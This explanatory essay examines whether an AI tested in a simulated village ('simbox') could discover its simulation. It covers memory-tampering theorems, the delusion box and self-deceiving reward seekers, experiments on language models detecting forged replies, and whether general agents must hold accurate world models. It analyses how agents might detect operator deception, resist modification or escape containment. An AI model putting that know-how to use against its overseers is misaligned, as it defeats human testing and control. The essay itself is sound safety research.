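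In discussion, Cannell has mostly agreed that a designer is an obvious hypothesis for such a mind, but he insists that this is very different from quickly noticing holes in the simulation. He accepts that a large civilisation of agents, running for long enough, could have a scientific revolution and eventually find that the evidence favours a designer. But he thinks an individual agent could not do this.

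An idea that would occur to people in any world is no evidence about which world they live in. Villagers would be about as likely to tell stories about creators and demons in a world that nobody made as in a simulated one, so a villager who hears such a story gains a hypothesis but almost no evidence for it.

Evidence can also come before the idea that explains it. A villager might record thousands of flawless nails without wondering about them, because it has no hypothesis that would make them significant, and Bayes' rule can compare only hypotheses that somebody has thought of. If a wandering storyteller then describes a god who makes things without their natural faults, a villager who has kept the forge's accounts can apply the story to all the nails at once. The odds it gives that hypothesis may change more in one evening than in its whole life before. If operators rely on villagers not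 having the concept, evidence will still accumulate unless they also prevent anyone from keeping it.

### Belief in a judging god

The religious version of the idea is enough to spoil Cannell's test, because it gives the villager a selfish reason to behave well. The villager only needs to believe that somebody is watching, which is true in a simbox, and that the watcher's verdict matters.

Cannell reviews the history of religion to see how likely such a belief is, and his findings are unfavourable to his plan. The earliest religions seem to have been forms of animism and ancestor worship, typically with a spiritual afterlife and some kind of judgement. He thinks the early Indo-European religion focused more on a final cosmic battle, but most of its descendants in Europe and the Middle East moved towards an afterlife and judgement. In the East they generally moved towards reincarnation, which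 usually depends on moral conduct and is nearly as bad for the test.

He finds some encouraging cases. Greek philosophers explored a wide range of beliefs more than two thousand years ago, and Confucianism shows little concern with any afterlife. The Aztec religion had an afterlife, but a person's fate there depended largely on how they died. One paradise was only for people killed by lightning, drowning or certain diseases. A villager who believed this might avoid drowning or seek it, but would have no extra reason to be kind, so the judges could still learn something from its kindness.

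The operators can write a religion of this sort into the world at the start, but they can't be sure it will last. In Cannell's own account, the Indo-European religions drifted in the wrong direction. If the operators step in to correct such drift, they give the inhabitants real evidence that someone outside their world is acting on it.

Atheism would suit the test better, but Cannell observes that it appeared late in history and may need a lot of experimental science to support it. A village with little science will probably come to believe in a judge, but enough science to doubt the judge would also give the villagers better tools for examining their world. In 2010, Cannell was willing to use heaven and hell to motivate the inhabitants of his openly religious world. That may be a good way to get agents to work, but a tester would learn almost nothing about their character.

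### What ignorance costs

The truth is easiest to hide in a very simple world, such as a bare room, because the agent has almost nothing to examine. But the agent also has little to learn from and nobody to be kind to. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Cannell's 2022 post, says his main concern is the trade-off between realism and containment. Testers need a realistic world to judge how an AI will treat people, but each addition may help the AI discover that it is in a simulation or escape.

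McCluskey's examples concern the size of the simulated world. He thinks a small village is probably enough to identify many kinds of psychopath, but testers need more than one group to see how an AI treats people outside its own. He also worries that an agent that sees few resources may be less ambitious than it would be in our world. But if its world seems to offer astronomical resources, it may try to build a computer the size of a planet. The operators couldn't supply the computation, so they would have to let the computer fail or shut the simulation down.

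Cannell replied that the physics of a simbox wouldn't support computers. Minds in it would be separate from matter, and running them would take most of the operators' computing power. A world can still look enormous without using much computing power, as the computer-generated universes of some video games do. He also saw no reason why a test of character should need more realism than a test of intelligence. This deals with the problem of the planet-sized computer, but the village's anatomists would still be puzzled to find nothing inside a head that could think.

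In the post, Cannell responds to the charge that ignorant agents aren't worth testing by saying that a simbox evaluates the architecture, the general design of the mind, more than the individual agent. In his account, an adult mind's abilities depend on its architecture, the amount of computation that went into its learning, and the quality and quantity of its training data. The simbox restricts the data, and to some extent the computation, while the testers look for the best architecture. The villager can know as little as a peasant, because if its design passes, the developers can train a new mind of the same design on the whole of human knowledge.

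This is a reasonable answer about intelligence, since a gifted child in a poor village can show its gift by solving the puzzles available there. McCluskey was fairly favourable in a later comment on *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, calling the simbox a valuable guide for testing AIs safely even if the rest of the post proves wrong. He was fairly confident that researchers could keep an AI from breaking out if they made this their top priority, but less confident if they had to balance it against other goals.

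It is harder to see why character would carry over in the same way. Elsewhere in the post, Cannell says that what a general learning system becomes depends on its objective, its architecture and, "most importantly", the data it trains on. The developers raise the new mind on different data. The villager that gave up its life for its neighbours had never read a history of warfare or an essay on how to test an AI, but its successor will have read both. Cannell proposes running many simboxes of increasing complexity to work out how altruism changes as agents become more capable. But if every world keeps its agents ignorant, the results can't show how a mind of the same design behaves once it knows that people build simulated worlds to test minds like it.

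## What can be hidden by altering its memory?

Operators who rely on input control have to act before the agent makes a discovery. Once the villager has noticed that two hillsides match, showing it other hillsides won't make it forget. Bostrom suggested that the director of a simulation could edit the brain of anyone who had become aware of an anomaly, or skip back a few seconds and run the moment again. Both are forms of memory control, the power to erase or rewrite what the agent remembers or has concluded.

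The operators can take away evidence that the agent already has by altering its memory. The villager who counted 1,000 sound nails went from odds of 1 to 9 that its world is simulated to about 2,300 to 1. If the operators erase its memory of 900 of those nails, the remaining 100 multiply the original odds by only about 2.7, to roughly 3 to 10. They must also erase its conclusion, because a villager who remembered being almost certain would suppose it once had good reasons.

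Editing the villager's mind leaves the rest of the village as it was. The villager may have written about the nails in a diary or told a neighbour, and the operators would have to alter the diary and the neighbour's memory too. Rewinding the whole simulation restores everything at once, but it works only if something happens differently the second time. If the village and the villager both follow fixed rules, an exact rerun will produce the same discovery, so the operators would have to change one of the hillsides first. Rewinding a few seconds would be enough for the hillsides but not for the nails, because a villager who has gathered evidence for ten years was almost as suspicious a few seconds earlier.

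The operators also need to know when to step in. Bostrom assumed a simulator with enough computing power to follow every person's detailed beliefs at all times. Cannell couldn't assume this, because he doubted that his operators could closely examine even every important decision.

### A memory that the environment writes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could tell that somebody had altered its memory. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which predicts the results of its actions by a form of Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. AIXI acts on its world from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches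 the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

Orseau and Ring moved the agent's memory into the environment. At each step the agent reads its memory and chooses an action, and the environment then writes the whole memory that the agent will read next. To keep the memory accurate, the environment would add only the latest action and observation, but it can write anything instead. The agent doesn't suspect tampering, just as most people don't suspect that anyone has tampered with their memories.

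The environment can't change the agent's program, however, and the paper leaves open what would happen if it could. In a companion paper, Orseau and Ring made the agent nothing but a collection of bits that the environment computes. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures all the problems of being part of the world but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

The first theorem in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* is that an agent can sometimes prove that its memory is fake. The agent chooses by a fixed rule, so it can work out what it would have done at each point in its record. If the record contains any other action, the record is false. Suppose the villager's rule is to boil river water before drinking it. If it remembers drinking straight from the river, it knows that this never happened. The agent can also detect a false observation this way if the observation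 would have led it to take a different action from the one recorded.

One might hope that nobody could forge a long life full of complicated choices. The second theorem rules this out. An environment can alter the memory again and again and still leave a record that passes the check. With blocks of four steps, it works like this:

1. The environment behaves honestly for four steps, so the memory gains four actions, each followed by an observation.
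2. It deletes the last two actions and their observations.
3. It replaces the last remaining observation with a false one.
4. It lets the agent carry on from this memory, and repeats the procedure.

In the table, *a* is an action, *o* is a true observation and *x* is a false one. The numbers are positions in the memory. After each deletion, the agent fills the empty positions with new actions.

| Steps taken | Memory before the alteration | Memory after it |
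|---|---|---|
| 4 | a₁o₁ a₂o₂ a₃o₃ a₄o₄ | a₁o₁ a₂x₂ |
| 8 | a₁o₁ a₂x₂ a₃o₃ a₄o₄ a₅o₅ a₆o₆ | a₁o₁ a₂x₂ a₃o₃ a₄x₄ |

The agent chose its second action before it saw the second observation, so a false observation in its place can't conflict with that action. The later actions, which depended on the true observation, are no longer in the agent's memory. The agent chooses its next actions in response to the false observation, so they are consistent with it too. After 1,000 steps, the environment has altered the memory 250 times, and the agent remembers 500 steps, half of them with false observations.

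More computing power would not help the agent, because the record contains no inconsistency to find. Orseau and Ring point out that the environment may also gather more information from the agent than the agent can detect. Here it has received 1,000 actions, and the agent remembers only 500. Cannell's judges could use this to offer one villager the choice between sacrifice and power a hundred times, in different circumstances, and each offer would seem like the first to the villager.

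### A trustworthy clock

The agent would notice the missing steps if it had a clock that the environment couldn't change, because the clock would read 1,000 while its memory held only 500 steps. The environment could fool such an agent only by inventing a past of the right length. Orseau and Ring proved their theorems, but they offer only arguments on this question.

They think an environment could fool some of these agents without limit, including one that tries to predict its observations correctly. One world might always show this agent a 0, and another might always show it a 1. In either world, the agent would eventually behave in a way that an ordinary program could predict. A dishonest environment could then compute complete memories of both lives and switch between them at every step. The agent would remember a lifetime of zeros at one step and a lifetime of ones at the next, and neither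 memory would fail the check. A reward-seeking agent such as AIXI has the same weakness, because in some environments it stops exploring and becomes predictable.

A knowledge-seeking agent, which acts to learn as much as possible about its environment, is harder to fool. Suppose a program could always predict the agent's next action. Then two environments could differ only in how they respond to an action the agent doesn't take, and the agent would never find out which one it was in. That contradicts Orseau's earlier result that this agent eventually learns what its environment is like. So no environment can keep predicting the agent's actions forever, and without predicting them it can't keep inventing a past that would pass the check. Orseau and Ring conclude that an environment can consistently fool this agent only a finite number of times. They admit a gap in the argument, since an environment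 might transform one consistent record into another without predicting anything.

This exception gives the villager little protection. A finite number of alterations may still be very large, and the operators may need only one to remove a discovery. They also control every clock in the village, so rewinding the village turns back the clocks along with the villager's memory. The villager then has an accurate record of a shorter life, and the clocks show no missing time.

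The argument also assumes that the agent has more computing power than its environment. Orseau and Ring's agents can do calculations that no real computer could finish, while their environments are ordinary programs. In a simbox, the villager runs on the operators' computers, so they can find out what it would have done in an invented year by running a copy of it through that year. They can then give the copy's memories to the original. This takes as much computation as simulating a real year of the villager's life, but the check would find nothing wrong, because a mind exactly like the villager's made every choice in the record.

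### When the agent knows its memory can change

According to the third theorem, an agent whose memory is unreliable can do better by acting partly at random. Suppose the agent has two buttons. The environment records which one it presses at the second step, and from then on rewards it only for pressing the other. After each failure, the environment restores the memory the agent had before. An agent with a fixed rule reads the same memory, presses the same button and never gets a reward, while an agent that tosses a coin is rewarded about half the time.

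If the villager acts partly at random, the operators can also rewind and rerun the same day without changing anything, hoping that this time it misses the clue. If it would notice the clue in 99 runs out of 100, they would need 100 runs on average to get one in which it didn't. But they would then be testing an unusually unobservant version of the villager, so they might learn little about how it normally behaves.

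Orseau and Ring also tried to design an agent that allows for changes to its memory. Such an agent doesn't know how long it has existed or what it has done, so to choose well, it has to work out which pasts could have produced its present memory. That depends on how it would have acted in those pasts, when it would have faced the same problem, and this leads to a regress. Orseau and Ring avoid the regress by giving equal weight to every possible sequence of past actions and more weight to simpler environments. But they concede that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

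Philosophers disagree about what to believe even in a much simpler case, which Frank Arntzenius published in 2003. The law of Shangri La requires that travellers not know, once inside, which path they took. A fair coin decides whether a traveller goes by the mountains or by the sea. Travellers who go by the mountains keep their memories, but those who go by the sea have theirs replaced at the gate with false memories of the mountains. A traveller crossing the mountains is certain of being there. Arntzenius thinks the traveller's confidence in having taken that path should drop to 50% inside the gate, because the traveller would remember mountains either way.

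*I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, a talk about this case, addresses whether our beliefs should fit only the evidence we have now or also our earlier evidence. Weatherson (2015) argues in *Memory, Belief and Time* that facts about the past can remain part of a person's evidence, so people don't always have to infer them from how things seem now. On this view, the traveller who crossed the mountains may still know that they did.

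If Arntzenius is right, the operators could give the villager reason to trust all its memories less just by letting it learn that they sometimes change a few. They could hardly use this to hide their existence, since the villager would have to learn about them first. If Weatherson is right, a villager whose memory is intact can go on knowing what it discovered. But a villager with false memories would feel equally sure of them, so Weatherson's view doesn't give either villager a way to check whether its memories are true.

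### Agents that prefer a delusion

An agent might also choose to deceive itself. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box", a device that alters an agent's observations of the world in any way the agent programs it to. They asked which agents would use it and argued for their answers, mostly without formal proofs.

A reward-seeking agent would set the box to report the highest possible reward forever, once it was confident enough that the box existed. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that the agent expects an average reward of *r* if it leaves the box alone, and that it gives the existence of the box a probability of *P*. Trying to use the box is worth at least *P*, since the agent gets full reward if the box is there. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if every world without a box would give the agent full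 reward. The first figure is larger when

*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 would therefore use the box by the time it was more than two-thirds sure that the box existed.

A goal-seeking agent would use the box to fake the observations that count as success, if that was quicker than succeeding. A prediction-seeking agent would feed itself observations that are easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent would generally leave the box alone, because made-up observations would teach it nothing about the world.

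The operators could take advantage of this without hiding anything. If the villager mainly wants to feel that the fever has gone, the operators could put a plant in the forest that brings pleasant dreams of a healthy valley. The villager might then never examine the nails, even if clever enough to discover the truth from them.

But self-deception may not keep a reward-seeking agent ignorant, because it only needs to fake its reward and can still receive accurate information about everything else. Ring and Orseau also argue that if the environment can change such an agent's program, the agent will behave much like one that wants only to survive, because a change would end its perfect reward. It would then have a strong reason to find out who could make that change. But trying to survive might also limit its search. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent for one step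 whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. A survival-seeking agent would eventually stop trying that action, so it would never learn if the action later became safe.

An agent can refuse the delusion box without valuing knowledge for its own sake. Bill Hibbard's reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposes agents whose goals concern the state of the world, as their own model represents it, rather than the observations they receive. A villager of this kind that wanted its neighbours to be healthy would gain nothing from the dreams, because it would know its neighbours were still ill. Hibbard accepts that such an agent needs an accurate model of the world, but says that an agent without one has simpler problems. For example, it may shoot itself if it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

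### Forged replies in language models

Experimenters have tested language models in a situation like the one in Orseau and Ring's first theorem. Each time a chat model answers, it reads the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Whoever controls the conversation can insert replies that the model never wrote, much as the environment in the theorem writes the agent's memory.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice text forged in their name. They used low-stakes questions, such as whether the model preferred independent or blockbuster games, and kept only those that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. Then they inserted text in the model's name that argued for the other answer. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 whether somebody had tampered with its replies, it recognised between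 9% and 35% of the forgeries, depending on where the text was inserted, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful prompting, it caught 95% of forged reasoning.

The model often went back to its usual answer even when it didn't identify the forgery. A foreign style mainly affected whether models recognised a forgery, while an uncharacteristic opinion mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. An operator who imitated the agent's style would therefore be harder to catch. Models can also disown replies without good reason. In a test on programming tasks, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work.

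A forger can also change what the model checks its words against. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. He then inserted the pattern of internal activity for "bread" into the model's earlier processing of the sentence. The model now claimed the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Inserting the pattern after the forced word had no similar effect. This suggests that the model checks its words against some trace of what it had been about to say, although Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

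Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, did something similar with Llama-3.1-70B, an older model from Meta. For example, they asked it to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". In the five subject areas where the model reliably noticed that the opening words weren't its own, it gave a probability of 56% to 99% that someone else had written them. They then replaced the model's stored traces of the question with traces of a question that did ask about haggis. The probability fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth. They could also do the reverse and make the model disown an answer it had chosen freely.

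In both experiments, the forgery worked better when the researchers altered the intention as well as the words. They could do this without a full theory of the model's mind by copying the patterns they needed from other conversations. But they were trying to hide only a few words, and they knew exactly which ones.

### Does deception require enough understanding for alignment?

Soares was considering a far more ambitious deception. Whenever a superintelligence checked how much computing power its world had, the operators would have to give it a false memory of a satisfactory result, even if the check was as demanding as factoring a large number. He thinks this would be difficult because a conclusion affects much of what a mind later thinks and does.

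Suppose the villager has concluded from the nails that somebody built its world. Since then it has stopped believing the priest, started a list of flawless hinges and packed a bag for a journey to the edge of the world. If the operators delete only the conclusion, the villager will find the bag and the list and wonder what they are for. To hide the discovery, the operators would have to find and change every such trace. If an agent suspected the operators, it could make this harder by connecting its conclusions to as much of its other thinking as possible.

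The operators' work would never end, because an agent that keeps learning can reach the same conclusion by a new route. Soares gives the example of an AI in Minecraft that starts to wonder where the English words on the signs come from. The operators would have to notice this thought as it began and lead the AI smoothly to a false explanation. Soares says they would need many such operations, each of which must keep working as the AI becomes more capable. He concludes that people who could do all this would understand the AI well enough to align it, which means giving it goals that are good for people, and would not need to deceive it.

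Rewinding to a saved copy complicates this argument. A copy from before the discovery contains no trace of it, so the operators have nothing to find and remove. They can restore the copy without understanding its contents, just as anyone can restore a backup of a document in a language they can't read. If they rewind the whole village, the bag and the list disappear too.

The operators still have to know when to rewind. A villager that worked out the truth and told nobody might behave just as before, and they could catch it only by recognising the idea in its thoughts. That takes some understanding of its mind, though much less than rewriting the idea everywhere. They could avoid reading or editing its thoughts at all by rewinding on a schedule. If they were confident that the villager needed at least ten years to discover the truth, they could restore the original copy after nine. They might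 be wrong about how long it needed, especially with a cleverer villager.

The villager would also lose everything it learned in those nine years. The operators could watch as many nine-year lives as their computers could run, but they would never see what the villager does in its eleventh year. This may be acceptable in a simbox, where the operators want to compare designs. Erasing memories would be much less useful with the agents in Cannell's 2010 plan, whose research would have to build on earlier results.

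Soares, however, was discussing an AI that its developers mean to release into the real world, where it must keep learning and remember what it has done. If the developers restored last week's copy of the AI, it would find evidence of what it had done since, such as letters it had sent and people who remembered talking to it. To deceive such an AI for long, the developers would have to edit its mind repeatedly, and Soares is probably right that this would require understanding that mind deeply.

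It is less clear that the same understanding would be enough to align the AI. To hide a fact, the developers need to find everything in the AI's mind that bears on it, but to align the AI they also have to decide what it should want and make sure it keeps wanting that as it changes. Knowing how to trace a belief through a mind would probably help with tracing a goal, but Soares states the step from hiding facts to alignment as his opinion and gives little argument for it. Developers can already edit some of a language model's beliefs, but neither those edits nor the experiment with "bread" can settle the matter, because Soares's claim is about a deception that lasts while the mind keeps growing.

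## What does "general" have to mean for the argument to work?

Cannell thinks a general intelligence could live and die in a village without learning that anyone built it, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a general intelligence would find out. Both could be right if they mean different things by "general", which has at least four uses. It can describe a design that could learn anything given the right experience, or an agent that succeeds at a wide range of goals in its own world. Theorists apply it to an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. People also use it loosely for a mind that can overcome any obstacle to learning the truth. The villager has to get different things right depending on which meaning is used.

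### A design that could learn anything

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell describes a general intelligence as a universal learning system like the human brain. He points out that when a brain receives no visual input, the parts that normally process vision can learn to navigate by echoes instead. He expects an artificial mind to adapt similarly to whatever world it grows up in, so a simbox doesn't need our physics to test it.

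This kind of generality is a property of a mind's design, which does not include the mind's beliefs. Cannell can therefore write that awareness of being in a simulation "has very little to do with the intelligence potential of a mind's design".

Psychologists similarly distinguish fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes this distinction and says that if intelligence is the capacity to learn, it would be a mistake to call somebody unintelligent because of a limited education. By that standard, the villager can be as intelligent as a modern physicist and still be wrong about its own village, if its teachers are bad and it seldom leaves the house.

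Cannell thinks a general intelligence needs a built-in drive to gain control over its future. He counts curiosity as part of this drive, for instance a reward for improving its own predictions. A villager with that drive would explore and form more accurate beliefs about the places it could reach. But the reward would give it no reason to care which of two observationally equivalent worlds it lived in, because both lead to the same predictions.

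In this sense, generality guarantees nothing about what a mind believes, and the operators can keep the villager wrong about almost anything by choosing what it experiences. Cannell's claim is then true, but nobody denies that a gifted newborn knows nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about a mind that has already learned a great deal, so a reply to them has to address what that mind can do.

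### Success at many goals in one world

Legg and Hutter drew on psychologists' definitions of intelligence to define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The villager has only one environment, so the nearest test for it is whether it can achieve a wide range of goals there.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't pass this kind of test without an accurate world model, meaning an internal way to predict the results of its actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it perceives.

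The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. At each step the agent sees the whole state and chooses one of at least two actions. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent chooses by a fixed rule without randomness.

The agent's goals are to reach certain states, immediately or eventually, often in a set order. The goal depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the sequence, so fetching water, heating it and then brewing a root in it has depth three. If a goal offers alternatives, such as brewing the root or finding a healer, its depth is that of the longest alternative. The failure rate *δ* is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success can fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 succeeds at least 72%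 of the time.

Suppose that an agent's failure rate is at most *δ* for every goal of depth up to *n*, where *n* is more than 1. Let *p* be the true probability that a certain action, taken in a certain state, leads to a certain other state. Then anyone who knows how the agent would choose can calculate an estimate of *p*, with an error of at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The proof shows how to get the estimate. Suppose that a fire spell, cast at the village hearth, works with probability *p*:

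1. Offer the villager a choice of two goals. It can raise its left hand and then cast the spell *N* times with at most *k* successes, or raise its right hand and cast it *N* times with more than *k* successes.
2. Once it has raised a hand, the villager needs no judgement. It only has to keep returning to the hearth and casting the spell. Its chance of success depends on which goal it picked, and the likelier goal depends on *p*.
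3. Ask the same question for every *k* from 0 to *N*, each time of a fresh copy of the villager. When *k* is low, more than *k* successes is the likelier result, and when *k* is high, it is the less likely one. A perfect villager changes hands when *k* reaches the median number of successes, which is within one of *Np*.
4. A villager with failure rate *δ* may pick the less likely goal, but only if that goal is at least 1 − *δ* times as likely as the other. If it changes hands at *k*\*, the chance of *k*\* or fewer successes and the chance of *k*\* or more must therefore both be at least (1 − *δ*)/(2 − *δ*).
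5. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the average, then implies that *k*\* differs from *Np* by at most √(*Np*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *δ*)).
6. Dividing by *N* gives the error of the estimate *k*\*/*N*. Each casting uses two sub-goals and the raised hand uses one, so *n* = 2*N* + 1. Substituting for *N* gives the bound.

For a spell that works half the time and a villager with *δ* = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 at *n* = 101 (50 castings) and about 0.0075 at *n* = 10,001 (5,000 castings). Even a poor performer needs a good model if its goals are long enough. With *δ* = 0.9, the bound at *n* = 10,001 is only about 0.022.

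The true error can be much smaller than the bound. In 50 castings of this spell, the chance of at most 24 successes is 44.4%, and of more than 24 is 55.6%. A villager that picked "at most 24" would have a failure rate of 20%, which is too high, so at *k* = 24 it must raise its right hand. By the same reasoning, it must raise its left hand at *k* = 25. The estimate is then 25/50, which is exactly right.

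Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the method on agents trained in a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions. However long the agents trained, they failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

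An agent with only immediate goals, however, doesn't need a world model. Suppose the villager only ever wants a patient's fever to break at the next step. It has to know which of two roots is more likely to work, but not whether they work 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect at its goals while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The operators could therefore have a capable villager without a world model if it never planned ahead, but it would be useless for Cannell's test, because acquiring great power takes long-term planning.

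### Random choices and hidden states

A real villager would break two of the theorem's assumptions, because it can't see its whole world and may choose its actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If the agent's choices are partly random, its failure rate has to be below one half. A villager that tossed a coin to decide which hand to raise would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about the spell. Below one half, it has to favour the likelier goal whenever the gap between the two is large. With *N* castings, the error is then at most

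√(2*p*(1 − *p*)*L*/*N*) + 2*L*/(3*N*) + 1/*N*, where *L* = ln(2(1 − *δ*)/(1 − 2*δ*))

For the same spell and *δ* = 0.1, this is about 0.12 with 50 castings and 0.0093 with 5,000. So a villager that acts partly at random can manage with a slightly worse model.

The result about hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. A blindfolded villager could act at random until it happened to reach the hearth and cast the spell. It needs knowledge only at the start, when it decides which goal is more likely. Cifuentes suspects that the result might fail if wasted time were penalized.

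Success here depends on the true states of the world, so the villager can achieve a goal without finding out that it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can perform perfectly on them without knowing the underlying world. It is an open problem which parts of the world it would still have to know.

Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs less generality than the original theorem assumed. The agent only has to be good at choosing between two simple sequences, such as casting the spell successfully three times running and failing with it five times running. The original theorem, by Richens and colleagues, used goals with a vast number of alternatives, one for each order in which the successes and failures could occur.

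### What the villager can succeed without knowing

These theorems support part of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. A villager that can carry out many kinds of long plans can't be badly wrong about how its world responds to its actions. If the operators taught it that the fire spell never works, it would either correct the mistake or fail at some of its goals.

But the theorem shows only that an agent that succeeds at its goals must have accurate beliefs, which doesn't imply that any particular villager will correct its own. The operators could let a villager practise the spell all day and erase what it had learned every night. The villager would then keep failing at goals that involve fire, so it wouldn't be general in this sense.

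The model also contains no information about what runs the world. If the same villager made the same choices in an observationally equivalent village that nobody runs, the villager would be equally general, and Richens and colleagues' method would extract the same model. So however general a villager is in this sense, it can still have false beliefs about what lies outside the village.

Cifuentes's version doesn't get round this, even though its goals can concern things the agent never observes. Suppose we count the operators' computer as part of the villager's world, and let the villager choose between making the computer's fan speed up at most 25 times in 50 tries and making it speed up more than 25 times. To do well at such goals, the villager would need accurate beliefs about the world outside the village, which it couldn't get by observing the village. If the fan speeds up in 20% of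 tries in one world and 80% in another, and the villager observes the same things in both, it will choose the same way in both. It will then fail about half the time or more in at least one of them, and the theorem doesn't apply to agents that fail so often.

Some inside beliefs can also stay false. Suppose a fault in the operators' program makes the fire spell's flames turn green once in 10,000 castings. In 5,000 castings, there is a 61% chance that this never happens. A villager that knew the true rate and one that thought green flames impossible would therefore make the same choice for every *k*, and the estimate would be zero. Richens and colleagues note that there can always be rare events that an imperfect agent, or one with limited goals, doesn't need to learn about. This helps a simulator, since a well-made simulation would have few flaws and they would rarely appear.

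The villager may also be wrong about causes. Suppose whenever it rings the shrine bell, a candle goes out and a door opens at the same instant. It can predict both events perfectly without knowing whether the door puts out the candle or the candle releases the door. But it needs to know this to predict what will happen to the candle after somebody nails the door shut. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned what causes what. So an agent that succeeds across many environments, as Legg and Hutter's definition requires, has to know more than one that achieves many goals in a single unchanging world.

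The model also contains no history. It gives the probability of what comes next from the present state, and that probability can be exactly right whether the village is 5,000 years old or the operators started it last spring. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) likewise explains that a world model needs to capture only the aspects of the environment that are useful for prediction and decisions.

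The villager might even predict the spell perfectly but, if asked, wrongly explain it as a favour from the spirits. The theorem shows that the villager's choices contain the right probabilities, but Richens and colleagues warn that it doesn't show how an agent uses its model, or support "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows.

The theorem doesn't cover a simulator that intervenes, because it applies only if the rules of the world stay the same. If the operators cure patients at the well whenever it suits them, there is no fixed probability that the water heals for the villager's estimate to approach. One could treat the operators as a hidden part of the world that follows its own fixed rules. That might work for a program that intervenes automatically, but it would be a poor fit for a team of people who learn from watching the village and change their minds.

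### An ideal reasoner

Legg and Hutter's formal definition covers every environment that a computer program could produce. An agent's intelligence is the sum, over all these environments, of

2^(−*K*) × *V*

where *K* is the length in binary digits of the shortest program for the environment, and *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect there. An environment whose program is ten digits longer counts about a thousandth as much. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the agent with the highest score is AIXI, but nobody can use the measure directly to test real agents. Hutter had proposed AIXI in 2000, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts it among the earliest attempts to define intelligence universally.

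Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction, makes few mistakes. If a program without randomness generates a sequence of digits, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the program's length, however long the sequence. An agent that only watched its world would therefore soon predict almost everything it saw, which would nearly settle the question of inside beliefs.

Because AIXI also acts, it can keep a false belief about its own world forever. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that it learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not of other actions.

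They prove this by giving AIXI what they call a dogmatic prior. In the village, the dogma might be that anyone who crosses the river will suffer for eternity. Suppose AIXI starts out believing this at odds of 10 to 1. As long as it stays on its own side, the world with the curse and the world without it look the same, so the odds never change. If rewards run from 0 to 1, crossing is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, because it brings no reward if the curse is real. If AIXI expects more than 0.1 from staying at home, it will never cross, so it will never discover that there is no curse.

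AIXI already has unlimited computation, so more wouldn't help. It lacks the result of an experiment it has no reason to try. This counts against the idea that an agent that works out all the consequences of its beliefs will eventually find the false ones. Leike and Hutter suggest that an extra tendency to explore would reduce the problem, and an agent that valued knowledge for its own sake might also cross the river. But the operators might not need to build the dogma into the villager's mind. They could punish the first few people who crossed, and the survivors might then teach others not to.

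Outside beliefs are less well grounded, because AIXI's starting odds depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. The language determines the length of each program, and so the weight that AIXI gives it. Translating from one general-purpose language to another changes the lengths by at most a constant. When AIXI only has to predict, that constant leads to some extra mistakes early on. But when two worlds are observationally equivalent, no observation can correct its effect on the odds between them. If a change of language shortens the simulated village's program by 20 binary digits and leaves the unsimulated village's program unchanged, the odds of being in a simulation become about a million times higher.

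Leike and Hutter found that the intelligence score depends on the choice of language. If we measure intelligence in one language and take AIXI's starting beliefs from another, AIXI can score close to the minimum. Any program for choosing actions can score close to the maximum if we pick a suitable language. So "an ideal reasoner" could refer to many different agents, and two of them with exactly the same history could disagree completely about whether anyone built their world.

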